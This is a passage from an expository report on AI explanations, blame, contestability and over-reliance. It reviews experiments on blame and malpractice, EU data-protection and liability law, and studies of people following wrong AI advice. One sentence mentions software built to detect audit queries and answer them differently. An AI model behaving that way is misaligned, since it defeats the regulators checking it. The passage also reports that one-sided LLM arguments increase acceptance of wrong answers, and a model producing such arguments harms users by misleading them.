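| 1: Developer | 3.51 | 3.78 | 5.25 | 0.17 |
| 1: User | 3.91 | 3.90 | 5.07 | 0.08 |
| 2: AI system | 3.62 | 3.04 | 3.71 | 0.02 |
| 2: Developer | 4.27 | 3.96 | 4.96 | 0.06 |
| 2: User | 4.74 | 4.54 | 5.06 | 0.02 |
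| 3: AI system | 3.05 | 3.19 | 3.17 | 0.00 |
| 3: Developer | 3.88 | 4.02 | 4.88 | 0.07 |
| 3: User | 4.65 | 4.69 | 4.93 | 0.01 |

In all three studies, the developer's ratings changed little after an ordinary explanation and rose clearly after a discriminatory one. For the user, the rise shrank from more than a point in Study 1 to about a quarter of a point in Study 3. The outcome mattered more to how participants judged the hospital. When Taylor died, blame of the hospital rose from 4.40 to 5.16 in Study 2 and from 4.35 to 5.17 in Study 3. The researchers suggest that people blame each party for what it seems to control, which for developers includes the reasons a system uses and for users the setting where it can do harm.

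When the researchers pooled the three studies, ordinary explanations had no significant effect on blame of any party. Discriminatory explanations affected blame of the developer most, blame of the user less, and blame of the AI system hardly at all.

### What the experiments leave of the hope and the fear

These results count against the hope that an explanation alone will direct people to the responsible humans. Participants already blamed developers and users heavily when the system gave no explanation. They also thought that both had a greater duty than the AI system to ensure a correct decision, and explanations made little or no difference to that either.

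The results also count against the concern, raised by the same researchers a year earlier, that explanations would draw blame towards the machine. In Study 2, blame of the AI system was 0.58 points lower with an ordinary explanation than with none, although the difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

Participants' comments suggest that people can blame a machine more without blaming its makers less. The researchers sorted 993 comments in which people justified how much they had blamed the AI system. The 417 people who stressed the machine's own role blamed it about 1.8 points more than others did, after adjustment for their other comments, and they also blamed the developer slightly more.

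The content of an explanation did affect blame. A reason that revealed a wrong counted as evidence against the developer, which supports the view that explanations can expose forbidden factors. But this also gives developers a motive to leave such factors out. Lima and colleagues find it somewhat reassuring that merely adding an explanation did not shift blame, because a developer who wanted to escape blame would have to shape the content deliberately. The reason in the bank's letter, "debts too high", resembles the ordinary explanation in Study 1, since both give a proper reason that concerns the applicant. The letter would therefore probably not change whom people blame.

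The experiments tested only part of the 2022 argument. Participants rated the AI system, the developer and the user, but not Taylor, so the experiments provide no evidence on whether an explanation makes people blame the decision subject. The claim that it does is arguably the more worrying one for someone who has just read that her debts are too high. The experiments also did not test Elish's idea, because the user was a firm or a hospital, and no individual employee signed the decision.

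The studies have other limits. The researchers chose sample sizes for the first two studies to detect medium-sized effects, and only Study 3 was large enough to have a good chance of detecting a small one. Even there, the 95% confidence interval for the effect of an ordinary explanation on blame of the developer runs from -0.27 to 0.55 points, so an increase of half a point remains possible. The explanations were single sentences, and participants had no reason to doubt them. Participants also read about a stranger, and people may react differently to a decision about themselves. Finally, a participant who rates a developer's blame at 5 out of 6 has not decided whether the developer should face a sanction, such as a fine.

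An older experiment with robots had a different result. According to Lima and colleagues, *Who Should I Blame?* (Kim and Hinds, 2006) found that people blamed a robot's users less when the robot explained why it had made a mistake. This result is more consistent with the fear that explanations excuse humans. But explaining a mistake may differ from giving a reason for a decision, because it can show that the user did not cause the mistake, in which case the reduced blame may have been fair.

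The way a machine is described may also affect whom people blame. NC State reports an experiment by Furlough, Stokes and Gillan in which participants usually blamed the robot when told that it was autonomous and that the human was only monitoring it. Lima and colleagues tried something similar in Study 3 by telling some participants that the hospital's system had learned without explicit rules. This barely changed how autonomous participants thought the system was, so the researchers dropped the comparison.

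### Mock juries and the AI's recorded findings

No one seems to have directly replicated the three studies. The most similar later experiments concern doctors and ask people to judge liability as a juror would, which is closer to accountability than a rating of blame. These experiments mostly vary what the AI system recommended or found, not the reasons it gave, so their results are more relevant to logs than to explanations.

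Legal scholars had argued that doctors would increase their liability by following unusual advice from an AI system. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, tested this on a nationally representative sample of 2,000 US adults. In each scenario, an AI system recommended standard or non-standard care, the doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient came to harm. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, summarise the US evidence as suggesting the opposite, that lay jurors are more likely to hold doctors liable for rejecting AI advice. Their own trial tests whether this extends to countries where court-appointed experts determine liability.

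The problem is worse for radiologists, because an AI tool may have marked the abnormality they missed. In a 2025 *NEJM AI* study, Michael Bernstein and colleagues gave more than 1,300 people accounts of such cases. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports that participants considered radiologists more culpable for missing an abnormality if AI had detected it. Bernstein warned that this could leave a radiologist worse off than if she had missed the abnormality without using AI.

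*Radiologist burnout* notes that some institutions keep permanent records of AI findings on their archived images. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin, who observed that once someone has pointed out an abnormality to jurors, it is hard to persuade them to excuse a specialist for missing it. This bias existed long before AI, but a permanent record could strengthen it because the software's mark already points out the abnormality.

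Whether this blame is fair depends on how often the tool is wrong. Suppose it marks 100 scans and 60 of the marks are false alarms. A radiologist who correctly dismisses all 60 but also dismisses 2 of the 40 true findings has made the right decision 98 times out of 100. A jury would see only one of her two mistakes, next to the tool's correct mark. Telling jurors how often the tool is wrong seems to help. In the same study, according to AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*, participants judged radiologists less severely when they knew the AI's error rates.

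The group's next experiment, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, varied how many times the radiologist reviewed the scan. Its 282 participants read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed and left the patient with permanent damage. Nearly 75% found a breach of the duty of care when the radiologist had reviewed the scan once, compared with 53% when the radiologist had reviewed it twice, although the mistake and the injury were the same. Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* acknowledges that the study did not explore why. Participants may have taken the second review as a sign of care, which a jury could reasonably consider. But a hospital could also require a second review mainly for how it would look in court. In Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*, Brian Sheppard, a law professor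 and co-author, said that such findings could help hospitals decide which workflow to require and whether to settle a case.

AJMC (2026) cautions that the experiment cannot predict real outcomes, and that a second look might not help when the AI has missed the abnormality too. The reported results also cover only the radiologist, so they do not show whether jurors would have shifted any liability to the tool's maker. Radiologists disagree about whether the manufacturer should share responsibility. In a European survey that *Radiologist burnout* cites, 41% expected the radiologist to bear legal responsibility for an AI system's adverse outcome, and another 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer.

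If bank supervisors react as mock jurors do, a log could discourage the human oversight that the AI Act requires. Suppose the loan officer overrides a score of 0.10 and the borrower defaults. The log will show that she ignored a warning that turned out to be right. If she signs the refusal and the file contains an error, the log will show that she followed the score, which is probably easier to defend. She therefore has a reason to follow the score even when she doubts it. The radiology experiments suggest that this incentive might be weaker if the log also recorded how often the model is wrong about applicants with similar scores and what the officer checked before she decided.

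## The case for rights to evidence and challenge

Reasons and logs mostly help an organisation, or the people who work for it, account for a decision, but the refused applicant wants the bank to reverse a decision she believes was mistaken. She knows from the reason "debts too high" why the bank refused her. To prove the bank wrong, she has to find out which debts it counted, prove that she had paid one of them, and show that the correct figure would have led to approval. Some researchers conclude that people like her need evidence and a way to challenge decisions more than they need reasons.

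She lacks contestability, a way to have the decision reviewed and corrected. Freiesleben and colleagues define contestability formally, which makes it possible to work out what kind of evidence a challenge needs.

### Three ways a decision can be open to challenge

The definitions start from the bank's own goal, which is to lend to people who will repay. Let y be 1 if the applicant would in fact repay and 0 if she would not. Nobody can observe y in advance, so the bank has to rely on probabilities. Let p(x) be the true probability that someone with her characteristics, x, repays, and let τ be the cut-off. The bank knows neither p nor x for certain. It has a model's estimate, p̂, and the characteristics listed in its file, x̃. This gives three decisions that may differ:

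- Ideal: lend if `y = 1`
- Warranted: lend if `p(x) > τ`
- Actual: lend if `p̂(x̃) > τ`

A decision is normatively contestable if it differs from the ideal one, for example because the bank refused someone who would have repaid. It is epistemically contestable if it differs from the warranted one, because the model or the file was wrong. It is "somewhere contestable" if the model makes an unwarranted decision about the applicant's file or at least one close to it. Freiesleben and colleagues add a still weaker category, "somewhere inaccurate", for a model that gets the probability wrong for some nearby file, even if no decision changes.

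Normative and epistemic contestability both let the applicant hold the bank only to its own standards. She can argue that she belongs above the 0.50 cut-off, but not that 0.50 is too high. Freiesleben and colleagues accept that people can also challenge a cut-off on ethical grounds, but they leave such challenges aside. They expect most disputes to end in negotiation rather than court, and a bank committed to its own standards should give way when shown that it has breached them.

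### Why explanations show only that an error lies nearby

Legal scholars Andrew Selbst and Solon Barocas suggested that an applicant might use an explanation to challenge a decision by comparing how the model behaves with her sense of how it should behave. A conflict between the two would expose a fault. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that, even if her intuition is correct, the conflict shows only that the model makes an error in some case similar to hers, and the decision about her may still be right.

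An example adapted from theirs shows why. Suppose one characteristic, x, runs from 0 to 1, and the true probability of repayment equals x. The model estimates this probability as 2x when x is below 0.5 and as 2 − 2x otherwise. The cut-off is 0.50, and "nearby" means within 0.1.

| x | True probability | Model's estimate | Warranted decision | Actual decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 | Refuse | Refuse |
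| 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.52 | Refuse | Lend |
| 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.98 | Refuse | Lend |
| 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.90 | Lend | Lend |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.80 | Lend | Lend |

A bank refuses an applicant at 0.20 and gives her a counterfactual explanation saying that it would have lent to her at 0.26. She reasonably thinks that two people this similar should get the same answer, so one of the two decisions must be wrong. The wrong decision is the approval at 0.26, so she has shown that the bank should have refused someone else.

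LIME, which estimates how small changes to a file move the score, has a similar limit. At 0.60, it would correctly show that the score falls as x rises, although the chance of repayment increases. This proves the model's probabilities are wrong in this area, but every decision within 0.1 of this person is correct because the true and estimated probabilities both stay at or above the cut-off.

The third method, Anchors, looks for conditions that are enough to determine the model's decision for nearly all similar files. For a person at 0.55, one such condition is that x lies between 0.25 and 0.75, where the model lends. Someone who knows that x below 0.5 is a good reason to refuse will notice that the model lends to people in part of that range. This reveals a bad decision at 0.49, but the loan to the person at 0.55 was warranted.

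Such conflicts also occur in models trained on real data. Freiesleben and colleagues trained a deliberately overgrown decision tree on records of 1,000 German loan applicants. It refused one person a loan of 1,344 but would have approved the same person for 1,382. A model that refuses the smaller loan and approves the larger one is clearly flawed, but the conflict does not show which decision was wrong.

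These methods may find no problem with the loan refusal. They probe how the vendor's model treats files similar to the applicant's, and the model could be accurate for every one of them, since people who really have debts like those listed may well be poor risks. The refusal would still be epistemically contestable because the file does not describe her, and these methods cannot detect that.

### Evidence that can overturn a decision

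Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that bear on the decision itself. Only one, an incorrect feature value, fits the loan. In the earlier test, deleting the paid debt from the file raised the score from 0.10 to 0.70. A bureau would more likely mark the debt as repaid than erase it, so suppose the model gives the corrected file 0.62. That is still above 0.50, so the bank should have lent under its own rule.

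The argument assumes that the model is right about the corrected file. The bank can hardly dispute this without questioning the model it used to refuse the applicant. But she needs two things that an explanation does not provide: the data the bank used, and what Freiesleben and colleagues call "what-if" access, which lets her submit a limited number of altered files and see the resulting scores.

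Another kind of evidence is predictive multiplicity, in which equally good models disagree about the same person. Training a model involves some arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers that start the process. Suppose the vendor trains its model 100 times with different choices, and the resulting models perform about equally well, but 70 refuse the applicant and 30 approve her. Then 70 of the models are wrong if she should be approved, and 30 are wrong if she should be refused. A model picked at random from such a set therefore has at least about a 30% chance of being wrong about her.

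This is weaker than proof of a false entry. A bank could accept the 30% figure and still think refusal is the better decision, so multiplicity seems a better reason to review the decision than to reverse it. The calculation also assumes that the file is correct. All 100 models might refuse this applicant because they would all use the same false debt as input.

Finally, an applicant may have overruling evidence, which is evidence about something the model does not consider. For example, she might have signed a contract for a better-paid job that starts next month. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that using more evidence never increases the expected number of wrong decisions if the bank makes the best possible use of it. In practice, the bank has no model that includes the new fact, so the applicant has to persuade someone that it changes her chances enough to alter the decision.

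A successful challenge gets her the loan but does not by itself make anyone answer for the mistake. The bank could reassess her application, apologise and never ask the bureau why it listed a paid debt as open.

### Counterfactuals as a reason to look again

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, distinguish evidence that is enough to overturn a decision from evidence that is enough to trigger a review. They define contestability by the second, lower standard. This gives counterfactuals more uses, because they only have to show a serious possibility of error.

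In one of their examples, which is close to the refused loan, a bank's automated system denies Aisha a mortgage because her debt-to-income ratio is too high, but the ratio is wrong, perhaps because of a clerical error or an outdated record. If the bank tells her that a ratio below some figure would have led to approval, she can calculate that hers is already below it and realize that something is wrong. The applicant in the running example could do the same if the paid debt was more than €8,000 and the bank told her that €8,000 less debt would have been enough. But nothing ensures that the bank will choose the counterfactual that exposes the mistake. It might equally tell her that a higher income would have been enough.

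Counterfactuals are strongest as evidence of discrimination. "If you had been white, you would have been offered an interview" concerns the decision itself and may be enough for a challenge. This does not contradict Freiesleben and colleagues, who set ethical grounds aside. However, checking for discrimination takes many tests, because characteristics must be tested in combination as well as alone. A model might reject a black woman, and still reject her if only her race or only her sex were different, yet accept her if she were a white man. Three yes-or-no characteristics can be changed, alone or together, in 7 ways, and ten can be changed in 1,023.

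Huang and Grote want people to choose the questions themselves, within a limit, because they know their own circumstances best. Case workers who know the model and the law would help them. Letting people choose also makes it harder for a bank to pick whichever true counterfactual suits it. This proposal would give people nearly the same right as the "what-if" access that Freiesleben and colleagues recommend, although the two papers disagree about how much a counterfactual proves.

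### Five ways a challenge can fail

A challenge needs more than evidence. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) distinguishes five points at which a challenge can fail. The examples here apply them to the loan.

| Point of failure | Example |
|---|---|
| Opacity | The bank gives no reason for the refusal |
| Explanation without evidence | The bank blames her debts but won't show her the file or rerun it |
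| Evidence without a forum | She has proof of payment, but nobody will hear her case |
| Forum without standards | A complaints team hears it, with no rule about what counts as a mistake |
| Standards without remedies | The bank admits the mistake but does not reconsider the loan |

Stewart says that most explanation requirements deal only with opacity. To find out whether access to evidence matters more than reasons, he collected 168 disputes over algorithmic decisions from 2012 to 2025, in areas such as hiring, housing, credit, policing and welfare. He counted a dispute as successful if it led to a judgment or injunction for the people affected, a regulator's finding against the organisation, or a settlement of at least $50,000.

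Among the 120 disputes that had ended, 101 of the 109 with at least partial access to evidence succeeded (93%), compared with 1 of the 11 without access (9%). Explanations seemed to make no difference. Among disputes with access, about 94% succeeded both where the organisation had given a detailed explanation and where it had given none. All four disputes in which people had a detailed explanation but no access to evidence failed.

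These figures cannot show that access causes success, and Stewart does not claim that they do. Lawyers turn down cases they cannot prove, so many people without evidence never appear in the data. People who obtain evidence and find nothing wrong may drop their case before it is resolved. Strong cases may also be more likely both to get a disclosure order and to win. Government agencies, which can often compel disclosure, had access in all 34 of their resolved disputes, so there is no way to tell how they would have done without it.

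The group without access is also very small, and its size is uncertain. Stewart reports 1 success in 11 in one table and 1 in 13 in another, while the case list in his appendix contains 14 resolved disputes without access. Three of the failures in that list were cases against Uber and Lyft that ran into arbitration clauses, and two were complaints on which the US Federal Trade Commission took no action. No forum would hear those five disputes, whatever the evidence. In the one success, California reversed mass lockouts from unemployment benefits after a public outcry.

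Stewart coded every dispute himself. When he recoded 50 of them two weeks later, he made the same judgement about access in 47, which shows that he was consistent but not that another person would agree. Some of his judgements are debatable. He coded six failed lawsuits against online platforms as having full access, and attributed their failure to Section 230, a US law that shields platforms from liability for what users post. But courts dismissed two of the six, *Gonzalez v. Google* and *Force v. Facebook*, on the pleadings, before the plaintiffs could demand the companies' documents.

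People seem to rarely win disputes of this kind without evidence, even when they are given a detailed explanation. How many more would win if they had a right to evidence is unknown.

### Loomis and iTutorGroup

Stewart contrasts two American cases. In the first, Eric Loomis pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent, after a drive-by shooting in which he denied taking part. A risk-assessment tool called COMPAS rated him a high risk on all three of its scales, and the judge mentioned this when ruling out probation. The tool's developer, Northpointe, treated the weight of each factor as a trade secret. Loomis argued that this prevented him from checking whether the court had sentenced him on accurate information.

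The Supreme Court of Wisconsin ruled against Loomis in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). It reasoned that he could see his scores and check the 21 questions and answers listed in his report, such as how often police had arrested him. He could also argue that other facts showed the scores to be wrong. But the court barred judges from treating a score as the deciding factor in whether someone can safely remain in the community. It also required reports to include warnings to judges that the developer had withheld the weights, that nobody had validated the tool for Wisconsin's population, and that some studies suggested it might rate minority offenders too high. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2017 (SCOTUSblog, *Loomis v. Wisconsin*).

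Stewart codes Loomis as having no access to evidence, but his own definition counts access to the outputs without the logic as partial access, and Loomis had both the outputs and the inputs. Recoding this one case would barely change the percentages, but the discrepancy shows how much the classifications depend on the coder. Access to the weights might not have helped Loomis, because the sentencing judge said he would have imposed the same sentence without the scores.

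Loomis could have found a false arrest record by reading his report, while the refused applicant cannot find a similar error from the reason "debts too high". But Loomis could not find out whether correcting an answer would have lowered his score, or how the tool compared him with other people. A defence expert testified that the court did not know whether the comparison group came from Wisconsin, New York or California.

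The second case concerns iTutorGroup, a company that hired online tutors. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces employment discrimination law, alleged that the company's software automatically rejected women aged 55 or older and men aged 60 or older. Stewart writes that the EEOC could show this because it could examine results across many applicants. But the complaint, as HR Dive reports it, describes a simpler discovery by an applicant who was rejected immediately after giving her real birth date. About a day later she reapplied with identical information but a more recent birth date, and the company offered her an interview.

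She had run a counterfactual test herself, on a live system and without permission. The company denied the allegations but agreed to pay $365,000. Bloomberg Government's *EEOC Settles First-of-Its-Kind AI Bias in Hiring Lawsuit* (2023) describes this as the agency's first settlement over AI discrimination in hiring. JD Supra points out that the court made no major rulings on the technology, so the case set no precedent about what evidence applicants can demand.

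The two cases differed in more than access. The tutor had a federal agency on her side, the law forbade the factor she exposed, and the alleged rule was a plain age limit rather than a complex score. Loomis was challenging his own sentence, and courts may consider a criminal record. Still, the tutor's test supports letting people choose the inputs, since it required neither an explanation nor knowledge of how the software worked.

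### What EU law already provides

In the EU, a refused applicant has some of these rights under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 15 lets her obtain a copy of the personal data that the bank holds about her, along with any available information about where it came from. She could use it to discover the false debt and the bureau that reported it. Article 16 entitles her to have inaccurate data corrected. The GDPR also applies to the bureau, which the AI Act hardly regulates.

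Article 22 generally prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions include decisions that are necessary for a contract or based on consent, and in those two cases the person can demand human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. In a 2023 case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if, in the words Mondaq quotes, a third party "draws strongly" on it. Article 22 would therefore probably still apply when a loan officer signs the refusal but almost always follows the score.

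The leading case on explanations is the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The firm that made the assessment, now called Dun & Bradstreet Austria, gave her information showing that her credit standing was very good, despite the refusal. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the firm had not explained enough, but the city authority responsible for enforcing the ruling declined to make the firm explain more. CK sued again, and the Austrian court hearing that case referred it to the CJEU.

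The CJEU held that Article 15 gives people a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the firm actually applied to their data. It tied this right to Article 22, because people cannot effectively contest a decision they do not understand. A complex formula or a description of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The court suggested that a firm could meet the requirement by telling people how far different data would have changed the result.

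The CJEU accepts a counterfactual as a possible way to meet the duty, but Freiesleben and colleagues hold that such explanations do not fulfil the right to contest on their own. They think the GDPR could support more, including what-if access and a report on how far equally good models disagree, but they present this as an interpretation, and the CJEU did not require either. The refused applicant may gain more from the right to a copy of her data than from the right to an explanation. Neither right obliges the bank to rerun her file, and nor does Article 86 of the AI Act.

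Proposed changes to the GDPR may weaken these rights somewhat. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed letting organisations refuse or charge for access requests from people who abuse the right for purposes other than protecting their data. An applicant preparing a lawsuit might have to argue about her motives, although one checking a debt is plainly protecting her data. The proposal would also make it easier to justify automated decisions as necessary for a contract, even when a person could have made them.

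The revised Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, goes further on evidence. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. A claimant who presents a plausible case can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the manufacturer does not comply, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court must also presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, if technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely. The manufacturer can rebut these presumptions.

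The applicant cannot use any of this, because the directive covers only death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, not a refused loan. The AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in 2022, would have added disclosure duties for high-risk AI systems and a presumption of causation in fault-based claims, which can cover a wider range of harm. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. EU law therefore gives a patient injured by faulty diagnostic software stronger rights to evidence than it gives a person refused a loan because of a faulty file.

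### Trade secrets, gaming and the burden on individuals

Companies object that such rights would expose their trade secrets. Dun & Bradstreet made this argument, relying on an Austrian law that generally denied access where it would endanger a business secret. The CJEU rejected such a blanket rule. A company that claims secrecy must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which then weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. Stewart proposes letting the person test the model without seeing its internal workings. The person would get up to 50 queries to the version that made the decision, and would see only the scores. If the company had not kept that version, the presumption would favour the person.

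Enough queries can still reveal a model, and Huang and Grote warn that outsiders might reconstruct one or infer other people's data from its answers. Stewart estimates that 50 queries would cover less than 1% of the possibilities for a model with 10 to 50 inputs. But a user could learn a good deal about a simple model. By halving a €100,000 range of debt with each query, she could find the debt at which her score crosses the cut-off to within about €100 in ten queries. Fifty queries would be enough to do this for five inputs.

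Whether that matters depends on what she can do with the knowledge. A fraudster who learns how to avoid a fraud detector defeats its purpose, so Stewart would allow only licensed representatives or regulators to test such systems. A loan applicant who learns that lower debts help still has to repay her debts or forge documents, which a bank can check. Stewart points out that US organisations have tested landlords with paired applications since 1968 without the widespread gaming that critics predicted. Companies could also cheat by programming their software to detect test queries and answer them differently, as some carmakers did with emissions tests. Stewart proposes that regulators make unannounced checks to catch this.

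The burden on individuals is harder to answer. CK won a court ruling in 2019 over a contract worth €10 a month and was still trying to enforce it in 2025. Most people would have given up, and those with the least time and money would probably give up first. Ananny and Crawford raised the same worry that transparency leaves individuals to do the work. Stewart suggests standard sets of tests that run on request, reports in plain language and publicly funded help, and Huang and Grote suggest case workers. All of these cost money. Stewart expects few people to use the right, because Americans file about 8 million credit-report disputes a year out of some 200 million consumers, or 4%. Low use would keep costs down but leave most mistakes in place.

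Huang and Grote propose a simpler remedy for mistakes like the bureau's. The bank would show people the record it holds about them and ask whether it is correct. If the bank did this before deciding, the applicant would see that a debt she had paid was still listed as open and could send proof at once, without having to understand the model or suspect an error. This check cannot reveal a fault in the model or a badly chosen cut-off, so it would reduce the need for challenges without replacing the right to make them.

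## Whether explanations help people notice wrong decisions

The loan officer is well placed to catch the mistake in the refused applicant's file before she signs, and so is the applicant after the letter arrives. If both miss it, nobody complains and no supervisor questions the bank. Supporters of explanation requirements expect reasons to make such mistakes easier to see, while critics fear that a plausible reason will reassure people. Researchers can test this by giving people AI advice known to be wrong, with or without an explanation, and counting how many follow it. They call following wrong advice over-reliance.

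### A visible formula and an overpriced flat

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues ran four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of flats in New York with a model's help. Some participants saw only the model's prediction, while others also saw its formula, including how much it added for each bathroom or square foot. Within each group, some had a model with two inputs and others had a model with eight.

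In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the two-input formula were the best at guessing the model's predictions, so they understood it better. But on ordinary flats they followed its predictions no more closely than the others did, even though the model's estimates were better than their own.

The participants then priced an invented flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 per bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so its price was far too high. People who could see this in the formula still stayed closer to the model's price than people who could not. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices scaled down to typical American levels, had the same result.

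The likely cause is information overload. In the fourth experiment, some participants also saw a note pointing out that the flat was unusual, and the harm from showing the formula essentially disappeared. In the third, people made their own estimates before they saw the model, and those who then saw the formula corrected its mistakes better than in the first two experiments. These results cast doubt on the hope that people will notice a model's errors because they can see how it works. A points table would show the loan officer how many points an open debt takes off, but a flag showing that the bureau's record doesn't match the applicant's papers might help her more.

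### When explanations persuade and when they help

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) point out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that earlier studies that found explanations useful had used AI that was much more accurate than the people, so anything that made people follow the AI more often would have improved their results. The group therefore chose tasks on which people and AI were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 online workers to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test.

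On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence were right 89% of the time, compared with 88% when the words behind the answer were also highlighted. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on the other two tasks either. For beer reviews and LSAT questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right but less accurate when it was wrong, and these effects offset each other in the average.

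Book reviews were an exception, where explanations improved performance on the AI's mistakes by 5%, possibly because most people could recognise those mistakes unaided. In a sample of participants' accounts of how they had worked, 138 people said they had used the explanations, but only 17 said they had used them to check the AI's reasoning.

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) suggested in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that so few people check because checking takes effort, and that an explanation reduces over-reliance only if it makes checking much easier than doing the task alone. They tested this in five experiments with 731 people, who looked for the exit of a maze with help from an AI that was right 80% of the time. The explanation was a highlighted route, and when the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall.

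In the first experiment, with 340 people, the highlighted route made no clear difference to over-reliance in small and medium mazes but reduced it in the largest, which were 50 squares by 50. The estimated reduction was 1.74 on the statistical model's scale, with a 95% credible interval from 0.89 to 2.76. Format also mattered in later experiments, where a written list of turns, which people had to trace through the maze themselves, did not help. In another experiment, with 114 people, higher pay for correct answers also reduced over-reliance.

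Effort seems to matter outside mazes as well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people used AI suggestions to label data. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra work, or when they viewed AI more favourably.

The officer can't spot an error in "debts too high" just by reading it, the way anyone looking at the maze can see that a route goes through a wall. To make the officer's check as easy, the bank would have to put the applicant's proof of payment next to the bureau's entry.

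### The average across many experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. It measured differences with Hedges' g, which gives the gap between two average scores in standard deviations. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (g = -0.23). Whether the AI gave an explanation made no significant difference to either comparison.

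Whether people or the AI were better at the task to begin with mattered much more than whether the AI gave an explanation. In one set of experiments, people alone classified 81% of bird pictures correctly, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. When the task was to spot fake hotel reviews, people alone reached 55%, the AI 73%, and the two together only 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. If so, a loan officer's knowledge of credit files may help her notice a bad recommendation more than an explanation would.

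The same team's update, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covers only generative AI and uses AI agents to find and read the studies. It draws on 1,955 results from 420 papers. People working with AI again did worse than the better of human or AI alone, by a larger margin than before (g = -0.35), although only 171 results allowed that comparison. This time, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone.

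That result is more favourable to explanations than the 2024 result, but the team treats it as exploratory because experiments with explanations may differ in other ways from those without them. It also does not show that people noticed more mistakes. If the AI performs better than the people do, an explanation that merely persuades them to follow the AI will raise their scores.

### Explanations written by language models

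Older explanation methods mostly highlight words or rank features. A language model can instead write out an argument, which the reader can follow and perhaps find fault with. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, found that written explanations can help. Eighty people, in four groups of 20, answered ten LSAT questions with an AI that was wrong on four. Those who saw only the AI's answers were right 48.5% of the time. Those who also saw its written explanations were right 72.5% of the time, better than the AI's own 60%.

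The explanations raised agreement with the AI's correct answers from 62.5% to 89.2%. They also raised the share of its wrong answers that people corrected, from 27.5% to 47.5%. So the explanations did more than persuade people to agree with the AI, although people still failed to correct over half of its mistakes. The groups were small, and the paper reports identical test statistics for accuracy and error correction, which suggests a copying mistake in one of them.

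The benefit did not carry over to visual puzzles. In an experiment with 100 people, those who saw a language model's explanations corrected 16.2% of its mistakes, the lowest rate of the four groups with AI help, although the differences were not statistically significant. In a smaller experiment, 27 people solved each puzzle in stages. Seeing the AI's answer raised their accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8%. Adding a written or heatmap explanation left accuracy nearly unchanged at 48.8% but made them more confident.

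In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) chose problems that participants could not easily check. They gave five groups of 25 high school graduates questions from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam, along with a model's answers, half of which were wrong.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
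|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| An argument that the answer is right | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% |

The paper concludes that reasoning and one-sided arguments persuade people whether or not the answer is correct, but its figures don't fully support this. The full reasoning raised acceptance of right answers by almost 15 points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged, so people judged slightly better with it. People who saw arguments for and against did best on wrong answers, but each percentage rests on only about 100 judgements. Their 7-point lead over the group with no explanation has a standard error of about 7 points, so chance could easily have produced it.

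Asking users whether an explanation is helpful may not show whether it helps them notice wrong answers. Participants rated one-sided arguments helpful 83% of the time and the full reasoning only 56.5% of the time, but they accepted the most wrong answers when they were given one-sided arguments. A vendor that chose the format its users liked best would have chosen one-sided arguments.

These results fit the maze experiments fairly well. An LSAT question contains everything a reader needs to test the argument, whereas the exam problems required knowledge that the participants lacked. The loan officer could check the debt, but only by looking outside the explanation, which many people would not do. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that explanations with links to sources have reduced over-reliance in some studies, but that few people inspect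 the linked evidence.

### When reviewers can see the discrimination

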